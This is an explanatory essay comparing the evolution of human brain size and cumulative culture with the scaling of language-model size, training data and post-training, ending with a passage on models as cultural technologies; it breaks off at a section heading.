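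Until 1.8 million years ago, making a stone tool took two to four steps. By 600,000 years ago it took up to seven, barely more than a beginner can manage. After that it took up to 18, so Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a few hard steps can take more skill than many easy ones. The beginners also had far less time to experiment than a person has in a lifetime. But another kind of evidence points to a similar date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes experiments in which people today find some ancient techniques very hard to learn alone or just by watching, especially fixing a stone to a handle with glue. Tools made this way appear between about 750,000 and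 125,000 years ago.

On Gingerich's trend line, about 60% of the brain growth since two million years ago had happened by 600,000 years ago. Supporters of the capacity view can therefore argue that brains grew first and made complex tools possible. Those who favour the cultural view can answer that stone tools reflect only a small part of what people learn, since knowledge of plants, cooking and wooden tools rarely leaves traces. Counting the steps needed to make a stone tool also misses some improvements. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that toolmakers got much more cutting edge from each kilogram of stone between the first flaked tools and the time of the Neanderthals, after which this measure levelled off.

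The pattern of brain growth fits a self-reinforcing process. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the growth happened gradually within species and was faster in more recent ones. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge had argued instead that each species hardly changed and that the larger-brained ones lasted longer. In another analysis, which Ben-Dor and Barkai discuss, change within lineages accounts for 64% to 88% of the trend. Gradual growth makes a single lucky mutation an unlikely explanation. It suggests that slightly larger brains were repeatedly favored, but doesn't show why.

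### Small-brained humans and large-brained Neanderthals

*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. The trend line gives a brain volume of about 1,240 ml for that period, but *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) reports volumes of 465 to 610 ml, within the range of *Australopithecus* and of living gorillas.

The bones came from cave chambers 30 metres underground, in total darkness and more than 80 metres from the modern entrances. Cofran and colleagues think *Homo naledi* repeatedly took its dead there, perhaps by firelight. Some of the excavation team, including Hawks, have also argued that the species buried the bodies. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied in 2023 that there was no scientific evidence of burial, because the published data didn't establish that anyone had dug the supposed pits or laid whole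 bodies in them.

The shape of the brain is also unusual. Cofran and colleagues reconstructed it from the inside of the most complete skull, and it most closely matched *Homo erectus* from Indonesia, whose brains were 30% to 80% larger. An area low on the side of the frontal lobe seems to be enlarged and folded much as it is in people, who use it for speech and for making stone tools. If so, a brain can become more human in its organisation without becoming larger. Cofran and colleagues accept that the area may instead bulge because of how the frontal lobe sat above the eye sockets.

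If *Homo naledi* buried its dead, that would seriously challenge the view that brain size alone explains human abilities. It wouldn't show that culture was responsible, because a reorganised brain could also explain it. If the species didn't bury its dead, it is less puzzling. Its hand bones suggest that it often made or used stone tools, but archaeologists haven't found a clear toolkit with it. Cofran and colleagues consider it premature to credit *Homo naledi* with the advanced tools that others were making in Africa at the time.

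*Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain of about 420 ml and stood only about a metre tall. Its bones, found in a cave with stone tools, are 60,000 to 100,000 years old. Some of the tools seemed surprisingly advanced until archaeologists found similar ones on the island that were more than 700,000 years old. A brain the size of a chimpanzee's was apparently enough to keep a simple tradition going for hundreds of thousands of years. Both small-brained species show that the benefits of a larger brain didn't always outweigh the drawbacks, even among our close relatives.

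Neanderthals present the opposite difficulty, because their brains were at least as large as ours, yet they never developed anything like the later human variety of tools and art. The neuron scaling rules give no reason to think they had fewer neurons. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. The cultural explanation is that they lived in small, scattered groups and so had fewer people to learn from. Another possible explanation is that their brains were organised differently. Cofran and colleagues cite evidence that the cerebellum, which also takes part in language, is larger in modern humans than it was in Neanderthals.

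The contrast between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* may be smaller than it looks, because for most of their history Neanderthals made tools about as complex as those of *Homo sapiens* living at the same time. Neanderthals are good evidence that brain size can't explain differences between the most recent human species, but they are much weaker evidence against its importance in the difference between people and apes, because they could do a great deal that no ape can.

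### Three hundred thousand years without farming

Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that early *Homo sapiens* had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 11,000 years ago, so for more than 95% of that time people with brains as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering.

One possible explanation is that brains were still changing in ways that volume doesn't capture. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the early skulls were longer and lower than ours, and that brain shape reached its modern range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But farming didn't begin until about 24,000 years after the end of that period.

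Climate probably explains much of the remaining delay. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the last Ice Age was too dry and changeable for people to live by farming, and that the air contained too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. People in the Near East, China and the Americas took up farming independently within several thousand years of the end of the Ice Age. Their ancestors had been apart for far longer than that, so the same change in the brain is unlikely to have happened in each place. The delay therefore shows that a modern brain isn't enough for farming, but not that a smaller brain would have been enough.

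Human brains may even have shrunk as knowledge accumulated. Ben-Dor and Barkai treat a decline in brain size since the end of the Ice Age as established. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and dated the decline to roughly the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people in large societies could manage with smaller brains because they could rely on knowledge stored by the group. They compared these societies to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could.

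Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. More than half of the skulls were from the last hundred years. Few came from the period when brains had supposedly shrunk, and those came from places as far apart as England and China. DeSilva's team replied that the shrinkage was real and that only its timing and cause were uncertain. Smaller bodies might account for some of the shrinkage.

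If DeSilva is right about the cause, culture can partly replace individual brain capacity, which would count against the idea that more culture always favours larger brains. If Villmoare and Grabowski are right, brain size stayed the same. In either case, larger brains can't explain cities, writing or science.

### How knowledge can pay for a larger brain

Brains use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous, so they need to bring some benefit in return. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, argue that this benefit is useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. The team, which included Henrich, makes three main assumptions:

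- A larger brain is more costly.
- A larger brain can store more knowledge.
- Knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring.

Researchers tested the idea by simulating 50 groups of ten individuals with tiny brains and no knowledge. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. They learn from their parent or by themselves, and may then learn again, either alone or from other adults. Some move to another group. Some die, and the survivors reproduce. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, which in humans would take five or six million years.

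How much an individual learns alone depends on its brain size. An individual that learns from others gets most of what its teacher knows, plus or minus some random variation. Suppose a brain can hold 60 units of knowledge. If learning alone fills half of it on average, the individual ends up with about 30 units. If it instead copies someone who knows 50 units and loses 5% of that, it ends up with 47.5. Copying is better in this case, but it would be useless if nobody had any knowledge to copy.

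The chance of dying before reproducing is:

(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here b is brain size, a is knowledge, which can never exceed b, and λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. Suppose everyone in a group has a brain of size 50 filled with 50 units of knowledge, and a mutant is born with a brain of size 60. The table uses a λ of 1 and assumes that knowledgeable individuals tend to have slightly more offspring. The last column multiplies survival by births, scaled so that the typical individual scores 1.

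| | Brain size | Knowledge | Chance of dying | Births if it survives | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical individual | 50 | 50 | 9.2% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mutant with nothing more to learn | 60 | 50 | 15.6% | 1.00 | 0.929 |
| Mutant that fills its brain | 60 | 60 | 13.2% | 1.05 | 1.003 |

The larger brain reduces the mutant's offspring by 7% if there is nothing more to learn. If the mutant can fill the extra capacity with knowledge, the extra births just outweigh the extra risk of death. Selection favours the larger brain in this example only because of those births, since even a full brain of 60 carries a higher risk of death than a full brain of 50.

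Groups with more knowledge can also support more members. Larger groups contain more knowledge to copy, which makes larger brains worth having, and those brains can hold still more knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues think this feedback loop produced the human brain.

The simulated species fell into different regimes, depending on how often their members learned from others:

| Regime | Chance of learning from others | Animals the researchers compare |
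|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual learning | Below 20% | Beetles and buffalo |
| Some social learning | 20–66% | Capuchins and chimpanzees |
| Almost entirely social learning | Above 66% | Humans and their extinct relatives |

Cumulative culture is a special case of heavy social learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if a typical member had less than a 0.1% chance of learning on its own what the average member knew.

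Few simulations got that far. When the first generation learned only by themselves, copying had to be almost perfect for cumulative culture to appear. When social learning was already common, an accuracy of about 85% was enough. Fairly effective individual learning also helped, because it gave the first social learners something worth copying. Strong competition to reproduce made the outcome less likely because it favoured large-brained individuals who learned alone, and these populations often died out. In a separate simulation, Markov and Markov (2020, *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*) found that the loop starts more easily if some of the learned behaviours benefit the individual and others benefit the group.

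The results only partly match data from real animals. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The correlation was weaker in species that relied on individual learning, which fits the lack of a clear link in hoofed mammals and carnivores. But the correlation between brain size and time spent growing up was only 0.17 in the social learners, compared with 0.61 in real primates. The researchers admit that these two figures don't cover quite the same period of life.

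### Food, competition and helpless babies

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the energy a brain needs, in realistic units. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes and extends their work. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her eggs and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary tissue, so a 1.3-kilogram brain needs about 270 kilocalories a day. She uses her brain to learn skills that help her obtain food.

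She faces four kinds of challenge: looking for food alone, looking for it with a partner, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the proportions to find the mix that produced an adult with a human brain and body. The best match was about 60% solitary challenges from the environment, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals.

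Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a brain that needed so much energy. Competition between individuals started an arms race, but the brains it produced used too much energy to last. These results count against the popular theory that people became clever by outwitting each other.

These results don't rule out culture, because a human-sized brain in the model also required the returns to learning to diminish slowly, so that learning stayed worthwhile at high levels of skill. González-Forero suggests that culture could have this effect, since a skilled person with knowledgeable neighbours always has something more to learn. But the model doesn't include culture itself, only a curve for the returns to learning that culture might explain. The 60% figure is the setting that brought the model closest to the right answer, not a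 measurement of ancient life.

The 2024 paper models the change over evolutionary time. Evolution in the model directly favours a larger number of mature egg follicles, the structures in the ovary that release eggs, rather than a larger brain. The brain still grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, because the inherited changes that enlarge it also tend to produce more follicles later in life.

In González-Forero's model, selection doesn't act directly on the brain because he made fertility depend only on follicles and kept survival constant. It is more surprising that a human-sized brain evolves anyway. But when the model started from a different ancestral pattern of growth under the same conditions, the brain disappeared altogether. González-Forero says that his approach illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but hasn't established why it did. In *Why did the human brain size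 evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose building rival models and choosing between them by how well they predict fossil and growth data. This has only recently become practical, because a run that used to take three days now takes four minutes.

Steven Piantadosi, who also helped develop the information capacity theory, and Celeste Kidd have proposed a feedback loop that doesn't need culture. A baby with a large brain has to be born early to fit through its mother's pelvis, so it is helpless. Helpless babies need intelligent parents, and intelligent parents have large brains, so their babies must be born early too. Kliesch used the same helplessness to explain why babies learn from others, while Piantadosi and Kidd use it to explain why parents are intelligent.

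Piantadosi and Kidd simulated about 100 imaginary species of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations, according to Nautilus. Each species started with a random combination of brain size and length of pregnancy. Most moved towards small brains and long pregnancies. The few that moved towards large brains and early births had started out relatively clever and early-born. Piantadosi and Kidd also found that primates with more helpless infants tend to have more intelligent adults.

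The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy objected that a baby's survival probably depends less on its mother's intelligence than on how much help she gets from female relatives. Estimates of energy needs give this some support. Cofran and colleagues cite a calculation that an ape mother can't feed her young alone if her species has a brain larger than about 700 ml. *Homo naledi* was below that limit, but most later humans were well above it. Sharing food and childcare may therefore have been necessary for brains to keep growing, however clever the mothers were.

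### Does it matter which came first?

Some of the models' results are close to their assumptions. Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge supports larger groups, so it isn't surprising that large brains and large groups tend to occur together. Piantadosi and Kidd build each link of their loop into the simulation and find that the links can be strong enough to keep the loop going, at least with the values they chose.

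The cultural model's less obvious results are more useful. In its simulations, cumulative culture is rare and depends heavily on accurate copying, although neither result was built into the model. This fits the animal evidence quite well, because many species have traditions but very few build on them. The model also conflicts less with the capacity view than its name suggests. It treats the brain as a general store of knowledge, and a larger brain improves individual learning as well as allowing more social learning.

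Even if brains and culture each contributed to the other's development, we can still ask which changed first. The fossil record suggests that simple toolmaking came before brain growth, and that most brain growth came before tools too complex for one person to invent. But the first change need not have been the most important. A drought or a mutation might have started the process, and later growth would still have depended on both.

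A better question is what would have happened if one of them had been missing. In the cultural model, species that learn alone can evolve fairly large brains, but they don't develop cumulative culture. In González-Forero's model, solitary challenges are enough to produce a Neanderthal-sized brain, but only if the returns to learning diminish slowly. The model leaves open whether returns could diminish that slowly without culture.

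The stone tools archaeologists have from before two million years ago are no more complex than what beginners make. If they discovered techniques from that time that no single person could plausibly have invented, the case that culture started brain growth would be much stronger.

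## Size and training in artificial neural networks

Engineers can vary an artificial neural network's size and its training separately, which nobody can do with brain size and culture in human evolution. They can measure how well many such networks predict new text, then fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

### A formula from 2022

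The developers of the first large language models mostly favoured size. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. By 2022, the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, and most had trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so with the same amount of computation, a network twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. In one analysis, the team fixed the amount of computation at nine levels and varied network size. At each level, the error fell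 as the networks got larger and then rose again, because the largest ones had been trained on too little text. As computation increased, the best network size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

They summarised the results in a formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next token. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

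The team tested its conclusion against Gopher, a model DeepMind had already trained. They trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, but made it a quarter of Gopher's size and used more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
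| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

A network with a loss of 1.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.6%, and one with a loss of 1.94 gives it 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material, and the two models also differed in a few technical settings. Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable training runs at this scale.

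### What the 2024 replication changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they worked out the results for 240 networks from the position and colour of the points on a published chart. Their constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

The original constants were inaccurate for two reasons. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the extra loss from limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is about half as large.

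The new constants also remove an inconsistency. A network that is 1% larger has a loss lower by about α% of its size term, and 1% more text lowers the loss by about β% of the text term. Each costs about 1% more computation, so the best use of a budget is where the two gains are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the old constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which implies that it should have been trained on far more text. They put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other analyses put it at about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The new constants give 0.028 on both sides. For Gopher, they give 0.018 on the left and 0.048 on the right, so a little more text would have helped nearly three times as much as a little more size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several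 ways and confirmed its main advice.

### How far size can replace text

The formula gives a predicted loss for every cell of the two-by-two table, which nobody can complete for brains and upbringing. The table below shows these predictions using the 2024 constants, and lower losses are better.

| | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **70 billion parameters** | 2.031 | 1.974 |
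| **280 billion parameters** | 2.000 | 1.943 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right lowers the loss by 0.088. The larger network accounts for 0.031 and the extra text for 0.057, whichever we add first. The two effects add, which is the exception Lewontin allowed. Text contributed about 65% here, but only because these networks were trained on too little text for their size. Starting from Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, equal percentage increases in either would lower the loss by about the same amount.

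However, the effects of size and data add because Hoffmann and colleagues chose a formula that adds them. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effect of size depends on the amount of data. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting larger networks' results was about a third of the older formula's. Even if the effects on loss do add, the effects on exam scores may not. A model may need to reach a certain loss before it can solve a type of problem at all, in which case size and data could each be useless without the other.

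Increasing only a network's size or only its training text brings smaller and smaller gains. Doubling Gopher's size without adding text would have lowered its loss by 0.011, the next doubling by 0.0085, and the one after that by 0.0067. According to the newer constants, a network trained on only 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, 31 times as many as Chinchilla has. Even an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens, so extra size can reduce the need for text by a factor of about seven at most. With the 2022 constants, no network trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, whatever its size.

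Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, but only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies also pay for computation each time somebody uses a model, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train a small model on many more tokens than this ratio. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

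### Learning by trial and error

The formula covers only pre-training, in which a network learns to predict human text. Developers then do post-training, which increasingly includes reinforcement learning. The network makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and a program checks the results. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

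This kind of training seems to have changed how ability depends on computation. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI says that most language models had previously used about 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training. New methods for training models to reason through problems, which appeared around September 2024, made it possible to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

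Epoch AI gives a rough example in which a model needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new methods might achieve the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. These figures leave out the cost of the experiments needed to develop the methods. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

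OpenAI could have applied the same training to the larger GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, more experiments and more suitable problems. OpenAI also faced strong competition. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

So a model with less total training can outperform one with more if the training is of a better kind. Size and pre-training still matter, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, however often it tries. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that training for reasoning would probably have been wasted on a small model like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If so, reinforcement learning is like the upbringing of apes by humans, in that its benefit depends on the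 learner.

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't disclose the size or training computation of most closed models (those with private parameters) from 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But nobody outside these companies can tell from spending how they divided training between a larger network, more text and more reinforcement learning, or say how much of the latest models' ability comes from size.

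### Better text and larger teachers

The formula treats all tokens as equal, but a page of a textbook probably teaches a network more than a page of advertising. Developers now filter web text heavily and add synthetic data written by other models. The blogger and researcher Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has mattered far more in recent years than most changes to algorithms. Data quality can also affect the best network size. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter, and so a larger network on the same budget.

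A network can also learn from another network through distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the computation. The teacher's output provides more information than ordinary text because it can include the probability of every possible next word, so the small model also learns which wrong answers were nearly right.

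Distillation is probably the closest thing in machine learning to being taught by an expert. The student needs far less training to learn what the teacher learned, just as a child can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries to work out. The student's training looks more efficient than it is, because the teacher's training usually isn't counted. Someone still has to train a large model first, and distillation alone doesn't normally make the student better than its teacher.

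The gains from better data are hard to separate from the gains from using data better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach discusses Andrej Karpathy's attempt to recreate GPT-2's performance with modern text. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original was probably trained on about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which is less useful than training on new text, and had probably chosen a poor balance between model size and number of tokens. Gundlach suspects that better data alone made training only two to four times as efficient. The modern text may also have resembled the test unusually closely.

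### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. The name is misleading because most estimates also include improvements in data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model assumes that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty. This puts all the models on one scale even if they took different tests. They then assume:

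capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in computation but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

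That figure depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range across families runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table compares this estimate with others.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient training | 9× (3–40×) |
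| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess for all training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | 16–60× |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed size and data | 1.6× |

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. A company that is catching up may be able to distil a leader's model or copy its methods, so the leaders may improve at a different rate.

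Gundlach's low figure comes from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Every entry must reach the same loss on the same text with no more than about 124 million parameters, so the figure excludes gains from better data, a larger network or reinforcement learning. When he added gains from data and how it is used, his estimate rose to about 2.2× a year. The contest doesn't test its techniques in models thousands of times larger, and its founder expects that some wouldn't work at that scale.

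Some improvements become more valuable as models grow. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at one small amount of computation and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. The paper also found that combining improvements can bring a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains. Its largest experiments used about 100,000 times less computation than the training runs it drew conclusions about, so those conclusions depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

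Ho and colleagues' numbers imply that better algorithms and data alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the best models improved by 0.55. Better algorithms and data therefore account for a little over half of the improvement, though the uncertainty in k allows anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths. The rest is due to more computation, which the method can't divide between larger networks and more training.

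### When the text runs out

The 2022 formula assumes that a network is trained on almost every token only once. That may soon be impossible for the largest models. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a network on the same text four times was almost as good as training it on four times as much new text, but further repetition soon brought little benefit. A network that is too large for its training text eventually begins to memorise it instead of learning general patterns. Konwoo Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger measures against memorising, together with averaging the predictions of several networks, could match ordinary training with about a fifth as much text.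 They tested this on only 200 million tokens, so it may not work as well on trillions.

Size matters somewhat more in these results than in the 2022 formula. A developer with plenty of computing power but little text, a situation close to a child's, can use the extra power to make a model learn more from each sentence.

### A child's hundred million words

Home recordings in the United States suggest that young children hear roughly two to seven million words a year. At that rate, a child has heard between 24 and 84 million words by age twelve. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is more than 10,000 times as many. By 2024, Meta was training on ten times as much text as Chinchilla used.

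In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) write in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the two main contests allow up to 10 million and 100 million words, and that they have added a contest this year in English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want both more efficient training methods and models similar enough to people for experiments on them to be informative.

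In one of the tests, a model is given pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The winning model in 2024, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, was right about 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the intended answer about 89% of the time. The model did much worse on a test of basic knowledge about the world, scoring about 58% after 100 million words, where guessing would score 50%.

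It succeeded partly because it learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on either side, which gave it more practice from each sentence. The 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words, by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, also learned to fill in missing words, and its training changed which words were hidden as it went along. The organisers of the 2024 challenge found that entries using more computation tended to do better, even though all had the same amount of text.

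*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists tests of whether a language model learns words in the same order as children and whether the words it predicts poorly are the ones that slow readers down. These tests might show when a model has learned good grammar in a way very unlike a child's.

### What must be inborn?

Many linguists have argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar, so some of the grammar must be inborn. The BabyLM results weaken this argument, because the networks learned a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without being given any rules.

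But a network doesn't start as a blank slate either. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on so little text depends heavily on its built-in biases, which come from its design, training procedure and starting values. Researchers chose these features after years of finding out what works for language, a process a little like evolution. The results therefore suggest that a learner can do without inborn rules of grammar, but they don't show that it can do without other inborn structure.

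The networks' training text isn't much like a child's experience. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first BabyLM collections was the kind of language a child might meet. The text also came with its words already separated, while a baby has to find them in a stream of sound. *BabyBabelLM* cites a study of English, French and German in which training on the simple, repetitive speech adults use with babies didn't consistently improve a network's grammar.

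The size of the genome limits what children can inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one and must provide compact rules for growing and wiring it. So if pre-training does some of the work of evolution, it does so by separately adjusting a huge number of values, whereas a baby inherits instructions for building a brain that learns quickly.

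### A million synapses for every word

An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the closest counterpart of a network's parameters. That is about a million synapses for every word a child has heard by the age of twelve. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so by its standards a child's brain gets almost no training data for its size.

The formula suggests that the brain's size does not make up for the shortage of words. For 100 trillion parameters and 130 million tokens (about 100 million words), the formula with the 2024 constants predicts a loss of about 4.05, which means the network would typically give the correct next token a probability of less than 2%. Making the network infinitely large would lower the loss by less than 0.01. This calculation goes far beyond the data, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula already fitted badly for networks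 with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. But on the same formula, unlimited size reduces the text needed to match Chinchilla only about sevenfold, which is far less than the gap between the amount of text Chinchilla was trained on and the number of words a child hears.

This suggests that children learn more from each word than a standard network can, and that size alone doesn't explain how. The brain may have better learning rules or more useful inborn structure. Its many synapses may still be useful, since most of them probably serve tasks other than predicting words, such as seeing, moving and remembering where things are.

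Children may also learn language faster than networks because they see what people are talking about, ask questions and hear the answers. But children who are born blind learn to talk too, so sight can't be essential. So far, adding pictures hasn't solved the problem for networks. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, no entry that trained on both images and text beat the simple models that the organisers provided for comparison.

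## What machines take from human culture and what they find for themselves

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. A model could therefore know a great deal without having discovered any of it, and some researchers understand these systems this way.

### Minds or libraries?

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that a large language model is a cultural technology, a means of passing on what people know, rather than an intelligent agent. Writing, print and libraries are older examples. A library holds more knowledge than any of its readers, but people don't consider it intelligent.

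Yiu and colleagues distinguish between passing on knowledge and finding out what is true. A child who thinks a switch turns on a lamp can press it, see nothing happen and change her mind. Pre-training includes no such check, so if a text contains a mistake, the model learns it. People pass on mistakes too, for example when children copy the pointless steps of a demonstration. Yiu and colleagues think cultural progress needs both imitation and new ideas.

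*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows all of it. A language model similarly condenses a huge amount of writing, so someone who asks it for a job application letter indirectly draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues argue that more data and computing power won't turn such a system into an agent, but they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't learn about the world as people do. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents that are still developing.

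This view seems right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from. But an engineer also learned nearly everything she knows from other people and can still invent things. The view is easier to test when it predicts that models will be bad at problems that require them to discover something instead of following familiar patterns in text.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

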